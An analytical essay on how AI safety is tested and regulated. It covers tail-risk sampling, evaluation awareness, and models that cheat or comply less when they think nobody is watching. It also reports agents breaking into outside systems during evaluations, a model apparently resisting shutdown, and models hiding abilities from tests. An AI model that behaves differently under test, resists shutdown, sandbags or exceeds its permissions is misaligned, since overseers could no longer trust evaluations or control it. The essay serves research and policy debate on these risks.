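Most safety tests are far smaller, with hundreds or thousands of prompts and often a single answer to each. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) measured how much this can miss. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, such as asking how to write an email that tricks people into revealing their bank details. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when they took one answer to each and the model always chose the most likely next token. When they collected 10,000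 answers per request, with tokens chosen at random according to the model's probabilities, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%.

The 74% may be too high, because another AI model judged the answers and could have flagged harmless ones. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if every answer were harmless. But the same judge flagged at least one answer for only 17.9% of the requests to a different model, Olmo 3 7B, so its mistakes probably don't explain most of the increase.

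Even the limit of three in a million applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose that 1% of real requests are of a kind the testers never tried, and that the model fails on 1% of these. It then fails on one request in 10,000 overall, or 100,000 times a day, and the million clean runs are no evidence against this. Byrnes's car, which is reliable on a dry track but not in cold rain, has the same problem.

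With language models, the change in conditions can be as small as a rewording of the request, whereas rewording a prescription doesn't make a drug more toxic. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. In one case, Llama 3.1 8B had about a one in eight million chance of answering harmfully when asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When asked for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28%, about two million times higher. That wording was the most likely of the 25 to get a harmful answer, but ordinary users also word the same question in many ways.

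### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Developers can get more out of a test if they estimate how close each prompt came to causing a failure. Jones and colleagues did this for Anthropic's models. They estimated the probability p that each prompt would produce a given harmful output, even if it hadn't done so yet, and looked at how the highest p grew as they tried more prompts. They found that it roughly followed

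−log p = C · n^(−k)

where n is the number of prompts, and C and k are constants fitted to the ten riskiest prompts in the test.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a failure, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 chance. If p is the riskiest prompt's chance of causing a failure, −log₁₀ p has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it falls by a quarter again with each further tenfold increase in prompts, it will be 2.25 for 10,000 prompts and about 1.7 for 100,000. The riskiest prompt would then have about a 0.6% chance of causing a failure among 10,000 prompts and about a 2% chance among 100,000. A developer could therefore estimate these risks after testing 1,000 prompts, even if none had caused a failure.

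When Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000 prompts, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. In their main test of forecasts for the riskiest prompt, which covered several sample sizes, 72% were that close, and about a third were too low. A forecast that is off by a factor of ten would be useless for setting a bridge's safety factor, but a developer could still use it to tell whether to expect a failure next week or next century.

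Estimating p is expensive when failures are rare, so Angell and colleagues developed a shortcut. They altered a model's activations to make it behave badly more often, sampled k answers from the altered model, and corrected for the alteration:

P(harm) ≈ (1/k) · Σ p(x)/q(x)

The sum covers only the harmful answers x, where p(x) is the original model's probability of writing x and q(x) is the altered model's. If the altered model writes a harmful answer a thousand times as often as the original would, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of an occurrence. With 500 samples from the altered model, the researchers could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000, whereas 500 samples from the original model would usually contain no harmful answers.

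This is the closest AI developers come to what bridge engineers do when they calculate the heaviest truck load in 75 years from a survey of ordinary traffic. Both methods extrapolate from observed extremes to rarer ones, and both rely on future traffic resembling the sample. Jones and colleagues say they did not study distribution shift and that attackers may adapt their prompts. They also checked forecasts only up to about a thousand times the size of the test, so a forecast for billions of queries would go well beyond the range anyone has checked.

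### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, reported that a model had become more likely to recognise that it was being tested, which is known as evaluation awareness. Over an experimental training run, the share of test runs in which the model showed this awareness rose from 2% to 20.6%.

Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by counting how often a model's written reasoning mentions a test. This can mislead them badly, because mentions can become rarer even as models get better at recognising tests. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UK's AI Security Institute for two of Anthropic's models. Claude Opus 4.5 spontaneously mentioned being tested in 11.0% of cases and its successor, Opus 4.6, in 2.3%.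 But when the institute asked the models afterwards whether they had been in a test, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5%.

Low counts for other models need the same caution. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues Are Delivered* (2026) reports that 11 of 15 models showed signs of awareness in fewer than 5% of cases under every condition. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) found that most of the downloadable models it covered almost never mentioned testing. These models may be less aware that they are being tested, or they may just not write about it.

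For its newest models, Anthropic examines the model's internal activations as well as its text. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes the results for Claude Mythos 5.2 from its system card, the report a company publishes on a model's abilities and risks. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge model scored it. The judge concluded that in 43% of transcripts the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. For three earlier models, the figure was between 32% and 36%. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in his review, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), that Google's safety report on that model also shows much higher awareness of being tested than before, but he could not tell how much this was affecting the results.

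Nobody knows how reliable such internal readings are, because researchers usually have no independent way to tell whether a model recognised a particular test. Donnelly and colleagues created one by training a model to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognised a test, and not to mention testing in its reasoning. They then tried three kinds of interpretability tools on the model, including ten probes, without giving the tools any information about the symbol. None could reliably predict when it would appear. The training may have changed how the model represents tests, so the tools might do better on ordinary models. But the researchers think their case was easy in several respects, since the model relied on obvious cues such as exam-style questions.

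### Does it behave differently when it knows?

A model that recognises a test may still behave exactly as it would otherwise. Anthropic asks for this consistency in its constitution for Claude. To check whether a model complies, researchers have to change its belief about being tested and nothing else.

A blogger called peralice ran a simple experiment of this kind in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026). The models had to complete a task in an environment that offered a tempting way to cheat. In some runs, peralice began the prompt with a line saying the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only fell from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.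 If the result holds up, a developer whose test was obviously a test would underestimate how often Fable 5.2 cheats by a factor of about five.

Other experiments have changed the model's internals instead of the prompt. When Anthropic suppressed the activations in Claude Opus 4.6 that represent being tested, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic's earlier result for Sonnet 4.5 was similar. In *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers raised or lowered several downloadable models' awareness of being tested. According to Donnelly and colleagues' summary, this changed the models' safety-related behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied from model to model.

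A model's behavior can also depend on whether it believes it is being monitored. Fadelli's *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* describes an experiment in which researchers gave ten models everyday dilemmas and a rule to follow. They told the models either that someone might monitor their answers or that nobody would. On average, the models followed the rule more often when told they might be monitored, with increases ranging from about 5 to 50 percentage points across models.

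The evidence is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on what they did. OpenAI compared six models' results on a safety test, which measured whether they respected warnings, with their behaviour in similar real cases from anonymised logs of its programming tool Codex. All six did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points (Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026)), which is the opposite of what people usually fear.

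The models seem to have misjudged what the testers wanted. In most of the test runs, they wrote that they were being tested. When they guessed correctly that the test was about respecting warnings, they passed 61.3% of the time. When they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, they passed only 22.8% of the time, presumably because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers caution that the tests matched real cases only approximately. In 4.6% to 23.5% of the real cases, the models also wrote that they were being tested, so some customers may be getting behaviour adapted to a test.

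A model's ability to recognise tests would ruin them as evidence only if it recognised nearly all of them. Suppose a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. Only the other tests provide evidence, so n clean runs count as n(1 − r). If r is 45.5%, as for Opus 4.6, a million clean runs count as 545,000, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 3 in a million to 5.5 in a million, which hardly matters. If r is 99%, they count as 10,000 and the limit rises to 300 in a million, so at a billion runs a day the model could fail 300,000 times a day.

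The calculation assumes that a model is equally likely to recognise any test, but the most important tests may be the easiest to recognise. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that a model's awareness of being tested depends on how plausible the task is. To test whether a model would seize power, a tester has to stage an opportunity that the model would rarely meet in ordinary work.

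*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model so often said it was being tested.

Good results are also harder to interpret when a model can tell it is being tested. In tests by the startup Gray Swan, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took the top seven places for not cheating. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases, and Claude Fable 5.2 was also near the top, while Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% (UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*). These scores may reflect real progress, but after peralice's experiment one would want to know how many of the scenarios Fable 5.2 had recognised as tests.

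### The car that knew it was in a laboratory

Ordinary products have also been built to cheat on tests. From 2009, Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, which nobody turns when a car is running on a laboratory's rollers. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during tests and down on the road. Some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. About 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

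Products other than AI can also behave differently under test, as Volkswagen's cars did. Comparing test results with behaviour in ordinary use can reveal the difference. Researchers at West Virginia University put portable measuring equipment in the cars, drove them on ordinary roads, and found that they emitted far more pollution than in the laboratory. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015. OpenAI took the same approach when it compared test results with Codex logs.

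But at Volkswagen, people decided to cheat and wrote software to do it. Prosecutors could charge them, a colleague could have reported them, and outside researchers later found the relevant code. A language model could behave differently under test without anyone intending it. Heidari and colleagues examined six downloadable models and found that the activations in all of them differed between test prompts and real conversations. In the two models whose earlier training stages they could check, the difference was already there before the developers had trained the models to be assistants, and it became clearer in the first round of that training. This suggests that models learn the distinction from ordinary text, without anyone planning it. It doesn't show that the early models had anything like the thought "this is a test", since exam questions also read differently from chat.

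Investigators therefore have no line of code to look for, and the interpretability tools that might replace a code review did poorly in Donnelly and colleagues' experiment. Removing a model's ability to recognise tests may also make it less useful, because it probably recognises them with the same general ability to read a situation that it needs for other tasks. Volkswagen could delete its test detection without making the cars worse at anything except passing the test.

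Developers also cannot rely on fixing the test once. A Volkswagen could not detect the test equipment in its boot, but OpenAI says that each generation of models is better at spotting inconsistent tool outputs, artificial data and suspiciously convenient obstacles. Models can recognise even simulations built from real conversations. *Claude Opus 4.8: The System Card* reports that the model mentioned testing more often than other recent models, and that Anthropic relied partly on an internal trial and on test environments it believed the model could not tell from real use. That seems sensible, but the trial meant using the model for real work before anyone had a trustworthy test result.

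Developers can also try to fool a model's test detector, as an engineer might have fooled a Volkswagen's by sending the car false steering signals. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a study in which researchers trained a model to act differently in tests, then adjusted its activations until it acted in a test as it did with users. The researchers knew what difference to look for because they had trained it into the model.

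### The sensors on the *Titan*

A test that produces accurate warnings helps only people who know how to interpret them. Yudkowsky and Soares make this argument in *Won't there be early warnings researchers can use to identify problems?*, a page of their book's online supplement, using the example of OceanGate. The company took paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic* in *Titan*, a submersible with a carbon-fibre hull. When critics said the hull would fail, OceanGate replied that its acoustic sensors and strain gauges would give a warning.

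In January 2018 David Lochridge, OceanGate's director of marine operations, told managers that repeated dives could damage the hull and that monitoring was not enough because a hull could fail in milliseconds. He refused to authorise tests with people aboard until someone scanned the hull for flaws, and OceanGate fired him. In July 2022 passengers heard a loud bang on the way up, and the gauges then showed a permanent change in the strain on the hull. Nobody at the company treated this as an emergency. *Titan* made several more deep dives without trouble before it imploded in June 2023, killing all five people aboard.

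Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the sensors didn't help because OceanGate had no mature theory of carbon-fibre hulls and so couldn't tell which readings were dangerous. They think AI companies are in the same position. In laboratory experiments, researchers have sometimes induced models to try to kill their operators, and nobody can say how much of this was role-play and how much was planning. Yudkowsky and Soares also expect such warnings to disappear from tests as models get better at recognising when they are being tested, even if the underlying tendency remains.

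Measurement without interpretation can indeed give false comfort, but the lack of a theory was only part of what went wrong at OceanGate. Lochridge and the outside experts who wrote to the company knew enough to object years before the implosion, and OceanGate overruled them. The company could also have acted without a theory, for example by deciding in advance to stop diving after any permanent change in strain. That rule might have stopped the dives too early, but it would have saved the passengers.

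Researchers have also interpreted some warning signs from AI. Nanda's team used experiments to explain why one model appeared to resist shutdown, without a general theory of the model. It is less clear that this method would work on a model that recognised the experiment and had a reason to mislead the researchers.

### What the service record adds

Optimists can answer that people keep learning about AI after testing, from its large and growing record of use. By the rule of three, a month without failures at a billion runs a day would rule out failure rates above one in ten billion, a far lower limit than any test before release could establish. This evidence also comes from real use, so nobody has to guess what real use looks like.

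The record includes only failures that somebody notices, so it is good evidence about crashes and insults but much poorer evidence about subtly bad advice. Much of it also comes from older models with fewer tools. And it puts no limit on the risk of failures that need conditions which have not arisen yet. If none of those 30 billion runs gave a model a real chance to escape human control, they don't show what it would do with one, just as the good behavior of Soares's Bob in a small town doesn't show what he would do with an army.

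In 2026, AI agents broke into the computer systems of outside organisations during cybersecurity evaluations. The companies involved disclosed this and revised their views, as optimists would hope. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", explaining in its August 2026 risk report that the incidents had made the company less certain.

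But the companies had not guarded against the incidents well enough, despite their tests and the years of use beforehand, and the agents did the damage while under evaluation, when supervision should have been closest. A bridge that fails a load test does not damage other bridges. Optimists can reasonably call the incidents survivable failures like those that taught engineers about bridges and boilers, while pessimists can compare them to the bang that *Titan*'s passengers heard. To settle which comparison is better, researchers would have to explain the incidents well enough to predict what the next models will do in a similar position, then check the predictions.

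## Which safety standards do the differences support?

Somebody has to decide what evidence is enough to release the next AI model while researchers are still trying to explain the last incident. Stuart Russell and Samuel Bowman both think nobody understands advanced AI well enough to predict its behaviour, but they draw nearly opposite conclusions about what evidence to require.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. In *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing* (2023), he recalled that AI researchers used to build systems from components they had designed, much as aeronautical engineers do, and could usually predict whether a change would help. Because deep learning ended this, he asked for basic safety requirements and wanted the government to take any system that violates them off the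 market.

In Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Bowman expects that when companies build the first AI able to do expert work, their understanding will look more like "today's ML engineering than today's aerospace engineering". He advises them to build many ways of catching mistakes rather than aim for the confidence of aerospace engineering, which would take too long.

Bowman and Russell are partly answering different questions. Bowman is advising a developer that faces few legal limits and has rivals who will not wait, and he does not specify how confident that developer should be before a release. Russell is advising governments, which can change the laws. A government could accept that Bowman's checks are the best a company can manage and still agree with Russell that they are not good enough.

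### Build nothing more capable until a science exists

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the race to superintelligence until the science of AI is mature. Their best argument is that nobody could learn from a failure that killed everyone, so the knowledge has to exist before superintelligence is built.

Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026) argues for an international ban on developing more powerful AI. It argues that extinction could be more likely than not, and that other measures would not reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Supporters of a ban think governments could enforce it because training needs many scarce chips. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest a very low threshold, under which nobody could own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international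 monitoring.

One difficulty with a ban is that scientists can't study models nobody has built. Betley and colleagues found that training on insecure code made GPT-4o malicious but had almost no such effect on weaker models, so researchers might have missed the problem under an earlier ban. This difficulty matters less now, because researchers have explained only a small part of existing models and could spend years studying them. It is also unclear when the ban would end. Soares's 2023 conditions, such as having several teams with competing theories that have predicted strange failures, are the closest available criteria for ending it.

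The main objection, from Kraus, is that dangers may grow gradually enough for people to learn from early failures. If so, a ban would bring little benefit, and the world would lose whatever better AI could have done for medicine and science.

### Set a numerical limit

Russell would let a company release a system once it has shown that the risk is low enough. In a January 2026 webinar, he said the standard for extinction should perhaps be a "one in 100 million chance per year" (Stellar Moments, *Stuart Russell on Why AI Safety Needs a Voice Beyond Big Tech*, 2026). He had explained the figure in an interview, *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks* (2025). If people accept a one in ten million chance of a nuclear meltdown each year, he said, an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion.

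The limit is less extreme than it sounds. With about 8.2 billion people alive, a one in 100 million chance each year that everyone dies averages out to about 82 deaths a year.

Russell is less careful about how far AI exceeds the limit. In the interview he said AI systems were 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, while Mint's *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of catastrophic risks at New Delhi summit* (2026) quotes him as saying "we're off by a factor of 10 to 50 million". He was comparing an annual limit with insiders' guesses about the total risk, such as Amodei's 25% and the 10% given by Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Spread evenly over 20 years, a total risk of 20% is about 1.1% a year, or roughly a million times the limit. The guesses are opinions rather than calculations, but they would have to be about a million times too high for AI to meet Russell's limit already.

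Nuclear engineers can give a basis for their figures. Suppose a reactor's main cooling fails once in 1,000 years, and each of two backup pumps fails to start once in 100 attempts. If these failures are independent, the chance of losing all cooling in a given year is

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1 in 10 million

Engineers have records of how often a reactor's pumps fail, and they know how the pumps connect to the rest of the reactor. AI developers have no such records for the steps in a chain of events that ends in extinction, and they don't know how those steps connect.

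Russell says AI companies argue that governments must not set any requirement on risk because the companies don't know how to comply with one. He answers that this argument "wouldn't go down too well for nuclear power stations or for medicines". He imagines an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers. The birds keep eating the passengers or dropping them in the ocean, so regulators ask for safety guarantees. The companies reply that they can't give any because they don't know how the birds work.

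Russell is right that ignorance does not excuse a company from a safety rule. But officials who set a limit need a way to tell whether a company has met it, and they have none for extinction risk. In practice, his limit would ban any system that could plausibly cause extinction. Russell seems willing to accept this. He suggests that training a giant black box may not be a feasible way to build such systems, because it doesn't support the guarantees people need. When Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, Russell compared slowing down to driving towards a cliff at 40 miles an hour instead of 60. He wanted "a barrier across the track" that a company may cross only after it has demonstrated safety, according to NDTV's *On Risk From Superintelligence, Top AI Expert's Chimpanzee-Nukes Analogy*.

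Numerical limits are more useful for harms that people can count. Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level of risk for each type of consequence. He has suggested that an AI system might be allowed to impersonate a human once a month. If he means once a month across all users, even this limit is strict, because a model that answers a billion queries a day could fail only once in 30 billion queries.

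### License models like drugs

In *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, Gilman reports that Russell also says the White House has quietly begun talking to the big AI companies about a system like the FDA. The US Commerce Department had recently ordered Anthropic to suspend its model Claude Fable 5, three days after its release, because the model had shown in testing an alarming ability to carry out cyberattacks. The government lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. A licensing agency would make such decisions before a release, and companies would know in advance what evidence it required.

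The best argument for licensing is that it already works for drugs whose mechanism nobody knows, and that it makes the company pay for the trials.

In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether the FDA's method would suit AI. They call the method approval regulation, in which a government sets a minimum of experiments and makes permission to sell a product depend on them. They do not reject this method for AI, but they find four ways in which simply copying it would work badly.

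Regulators would struggle to define the product they would be licensing. Unlike a pill, an AI agent changes whenever somebody alters its model, instructions, tools or permissions. Regulators also face deep uncertainty about the harms. Investigators design a trial to measure particular outcomes, so they may miss a harm nobody has thought of. The risks may spread to people who never used the product, whereas patients in a drug trial mostly accept the risk for themselves. Many organisations are also involved. If one company trains a model, another builds an agent from it and a hospital connects the agent to its records, it is not obvious which of them needs the licence.

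Carpenter and Ezell conclude that regulators will have to learn by experiment, from other kinds of AI rules and from better testing methods. This seems right. In 2026, after they wrote, AI agents broke into outside organisations' computers during evaluations, before any decision to release them. The drug system suggests a way to address this problem too. An American drug company must send its plans and animal data to the FDA and wait 30 days before it first gives a new drug to people, so the agency has a chance to stop a dangerous trial. An AI regulator could similarly review a company's containment before the company tests an agent's ability to attack computers.

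### Make developers argue the case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use and setting. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and other industries have since adopted them.

Most safety cases consist of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect the two. A developer might claim that a model cannot help a beginner carry out a serious cyberattack, and offer as evidence that it failed 200 hacking exercises. In the argument, the developer has to explain why failing those exercises means the model would fail in real use. A critic might reply that the model could succeed with better tools, or that it was performing badly on purpose. The developer then has to answer each doubt or weaken the claim.

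This flexibility is the main attraction because it lets a developer who has no design theory use whatever evidence exists, such as tests, probes and limits on what the model can access. Outsiders must still be able to see how the evidence supports the conclusion and challenge the weak points.

But a safety case can become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision somebody has already made. A British military aircraft, a Nimrod, had a safety case when it caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people aboard. The official inquiry found that the people who wrote the case had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, and had missed the danger that destroyed it.

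Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers have adopted the term "safety case" but not much of the practice behind it. Aerospace engineers base their confidence in an aircraft on the decisions they made throughout its design, as well as on test results. AI developers mostly write their safety cases at the end of development, and argue that a model is safe to release because they could not find anything wrong with it. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start by listing hazards and to record how they dealt with them at every stage, for instance by changing the training data to limit a model's knowledge of biological weapons. In September 2026, OpenAI issued a statement on safety cases before frontier training, which would require developers to make at least part of the argument earlier.

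Starting earlier will help only as far as developers can foresee the effects of their decisions. An aerospace engineer can calculate the effect of a thicker wing spar, but experts did not expect that training a model on insecure code would make it malicious.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes other practices that don't carry over to AI. Traditional safety cases rely on engineers knowing the system's boundaries and how it can fail, but AI developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. They often lack agreed right answers to test against, so they may have to argue that a model is no worse than what people use now. A customer also usually depends on a model that another company maintains. If that company updates the model without notice, the customer's safety case no longer describes the system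 in use.

It is also hard to say how convincing a case needs to be. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a fragment of a case about cyberattacks that has seven parts. If every part must be true for the conclusion to hold, and the parts are independent, the confidence c that each part needs for 95% confidence in the whole is given by

c⁷ = 0.95, so c ≈ 0.993

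If a safety case depends on seven independent parts, reviewers must be about 99.3% sure of each to be 95% sure of the conclusion. If they are only 95% sure of each part, their confidence in the conclusion falls to about 70%. A case with 100 parts would require about 99.95% confidence in each. Developers can increase confidence by making separate arguments for the same claim. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, there is a 99% chance that at least one is. Standards for cars and aircraft software specify how much work a given level of risk requires. No such standard exists for frontier AI, so developers decide for themselves when they have done enough.

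In a newer proposal, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) would require the person who approves a release to show that they understand the system, its setting, the safety argument and the decision itself. The researchers point out that a good safety case used to show that its writers understood the system, but companies now work under time pressure and can have an AI write a coherent case that nobody there understands. The approver would have to explain the argument, reason with it, challenge it, revise it when the evidence changes, and predict what would happen if something changed. The approver would also list what they do not understand and say whether it matters.

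The researchers tried this on a fictional robotics company that wants a coding agent to write software for robots that work beside people. They found that trying to justify their understanding led them to improve both the system and the safety argument. But they played the roles themselves and did not give the tests of understanding to any real executives, so nobody knows whether a busy executive could pass them or whether passing would lead to better decisions.

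### Proceed with many partial checks

Bowman compares his plan to the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter. A company trains a model and audits it with many different methods, including interpretability tools and attempts to provoke bad behaviour. If an audit finds a warning sign, the company looks for the likely cause, returns to an earlier stage of training and tries again. Once the model passes, the company releases it gradually and keeps monitoring it. Bowman says Anthropic did this on a small scale with Claude 3.7, when tests of partly trained versions showed them cheating on coding tasks. Changes to the training partly fixed the problem.

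His best argument is that a bad model would have to get past every check at once. It would have to plan harm without leaving any trace in its written reasoning or its activations, and tell real opportunities from staged ones. Six independent checks that each miss one bad model in five would together miss about one in 16,000. But the checks are not fully independent, because a model that can recognise tests may use that ability to get past several of them.

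Bowman admits that repeated retraining can make his checks, like interpretability scans, less reliable. He thinks a company with excellent and varied checks might safely repeat the process thousands of times, while one with only two or three checks could go wrong after a few attempts.

How much a pass should reassure a company also depends on how often its training goes wrong. If checks catch nine bad models in ten and never fail a good one, a model that passes has about a 1% chance of being bad when one training attempt in ten goes wrong, but a 47% chance when nine in ten do. A company whose model has failed eight times has strong evidence that its training usually goes wrong, so a pass on the ninth attempt should reassure it much less.

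Narayanan and Kapoor also think society can proceed without deep understanding, but they rely less on checking the model. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and are especially cautious where lives are at stake. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis, sold by the health-records company Epic, which seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases when outside researchers checked it in a hospital.

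They also argue that nobody can make a model safe in isolation, because harm depends on the setting. A model that writes a polite email lacks the information to tell whether the sender is a fraudster, but the recipient's mail system may have other signs of fraud. They therefore favour resilience, which means strengthening the defences around AI and preparing people to limit damage and recover when something fails. They oppose policies that restrict powerful AI to a few companies, partly because a flaw in one of a few dominant models would affect everyone who depends on it.

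Their approach suits frequent, limited harms. Its weak point is the assumption that AI will spread slowly where mistakes are dangerous. A hospital may take years to trust a diagnostic tool, but its IT department could start using a coding agent in an afternoon.

### A coding agent in a hospital network

Suppose a company sells such an agent to a network of twelve hospitals. The agent maintains the software that sends lab results to the wards, and makes about 200 changes to it a week, or 10,000 a year. A bad change might attach a result to the wrong patient. An attacker might get the agent to leak records by hiding an instruction in a bug report. Pessimists would add that the agent might plant a flaw on purpose.

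A regulator who followed Russell would set a limit for each of these harms. If the limit is one patient-injuring change per decade, at most one change in 100,000 may injure a patient. By the rule of three, the company would need 300,000 clean changes to show this by testing alone, which is 30 years of work. But if human reviewers and automatic tests catch 99% of harmful changes, the agent only has to keep its rate of harmful changes below one in 1,000. The company could show that with 3,000 clean changes, or about 15 weeks of work. The hospitals would also have to check the 99% catch rate, for example by planting 300 faults and confirming that the reviewers catch them all. Neither result would hold for an agent that deliberately hides flaws, since it would choose ones that reviewers tend to miss.

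A licensing agency would probably ask for a controlled trial. The hospital network could assign programming jobs at random to the agent or to its own staff, and have reviewers count the faults without knowing who did the work. The licence would cover only that use and that version of the model, so the hospitals would need new evidence before letting the agent work on infusion pump software, and the developer would need new evidence before replacing the model.

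Whoever writes a safety case would start from a claim, such as that the agent does not increase the risk of a wrong result reaching a ward, and look for every way the claim could be false. Some of the evidence would have to come from the company that trained the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues note that customers would benefit from a ready-made safety case for the model itself, but that developers do not currently provide one. Under their proposal, the hospital executive who approves the agent might have to predict what would happen if the developer changed the model without notice. In the robot trial, Barrett and colleagues also considered code that had already shipped in products. The hospitals would face the same difficulty, because they could switch the agent off in minutes but the code it had written would still be running.

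Part of the safety case could rest on ordinary software. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* that nobody can understand an AI component well enough to give it the strongest kind of assurance, so engineers should trust it as little as possible and guard it with simpler systems. For example, a short conventional program could block any result whose patient number doesn't match the label on the sample. This check would work no matter who wrote the rest of the code, as long as the agent could not alter the check. Guards are harder to build when they need AI themselves, for instance to judge whether a written summary is misleading.

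Bowman would want the developer to audit the model before selling it and to keep monitoring it afterwards. A cautious hospital network could start with one hospital and keep the old version ready to restore. Narayanan and Kapoor would ask whether the wards could cope if the results system failed for a day. In 2017 the WannaCry attack disrupted about a third of NHS trusts in England. Some staff had to go back to pen and paper, which tested how well they had prepared.

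None of this evidence would satisfy Yudkowsky and Soares, because they are concerned about later, more capable models. They would ask whether sales of the agent are paying to train one. The evidence everyone else wants overlaps a great deal. A controlled trial could measure the failure rate for a numerical limit, its results could go into a safety case, and the monitoring Bowman wants could detect failures the trial missed. The remaining disagreements are mostly about who checks the evidence and whether they check it before or after the agent starts work.

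### If the harm would be global and irreversible

The hospitals could survive a bad change and investigate it, but much of this evidence becomes far less useful if a failure could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people.

Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg identified part of the problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), which discusses physicists' assurances that a particle collider would not destroy the Earth. When somebody calculates that a disaster is extremely unlikely, the larger risk is often that the calculation is wrong:

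P(disaster) = P(disaster if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster if it is unsound) × P(unsound)

Suppose a safety case concludes that an AI system cannot cause extinction, reviewers are 95% sure that the case is sound, and the risk if it is unsound is one in 1,000 a year. The overall risk is then 0.05 × 0.001, or one in 20,000 a year, which is 5,000 times Russell's limit. To meet the limit, reviewers would have to be 99.999% sure that the case is sound. Barrett, Fox and colleagues doubted that developers could reach even 99.3% confidence in each part of a small fragment of a safety case.

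Trials and partial checks also lose much of their value. A regulator can't run a trial that puts the whole world at risk. Bowman says his plan is for systems about as capable as human experts, but its assumptions are likely to fail for systems that reason far better than people, which might evade the checks in ways no human tester could foresee. He hopes earlier, safer AI will help find a better plan before such systems arrive. Bloomfield and Rushby consider resilience an important strategy for new technologies whose failures society can tolerate, but not directly applicable where the harm is existential or irreversible. They would still use its methods to detect near misses, so that people can impose controls before a system becomes too dangerous.

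Russell considers liability a powerful tool for ordinary harms, because companies that must pay for damage need insurance, and insurers insist on safety measures. American insurers did this for domestic electricity by creating Underwriters Laboratories to test products. But liability would not work for extinction, because nobody could sue the company afterward and no insurer could pay for the damage.

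Developers can offer better evidence that a model lacks the ability to cause a disaster, and if it does lack that ability, they don't need to show that it is trustworthy. For example, an agent that cannot keep itself running outside its developer's computers, even with expert help, is unlikely to take over the world, whatever its disposition. Tests can support this argument as long as the model isn't hiding its abilities. But the argument gets weaker as models become more capable, so it may be unavailable for the systems that worry people most.

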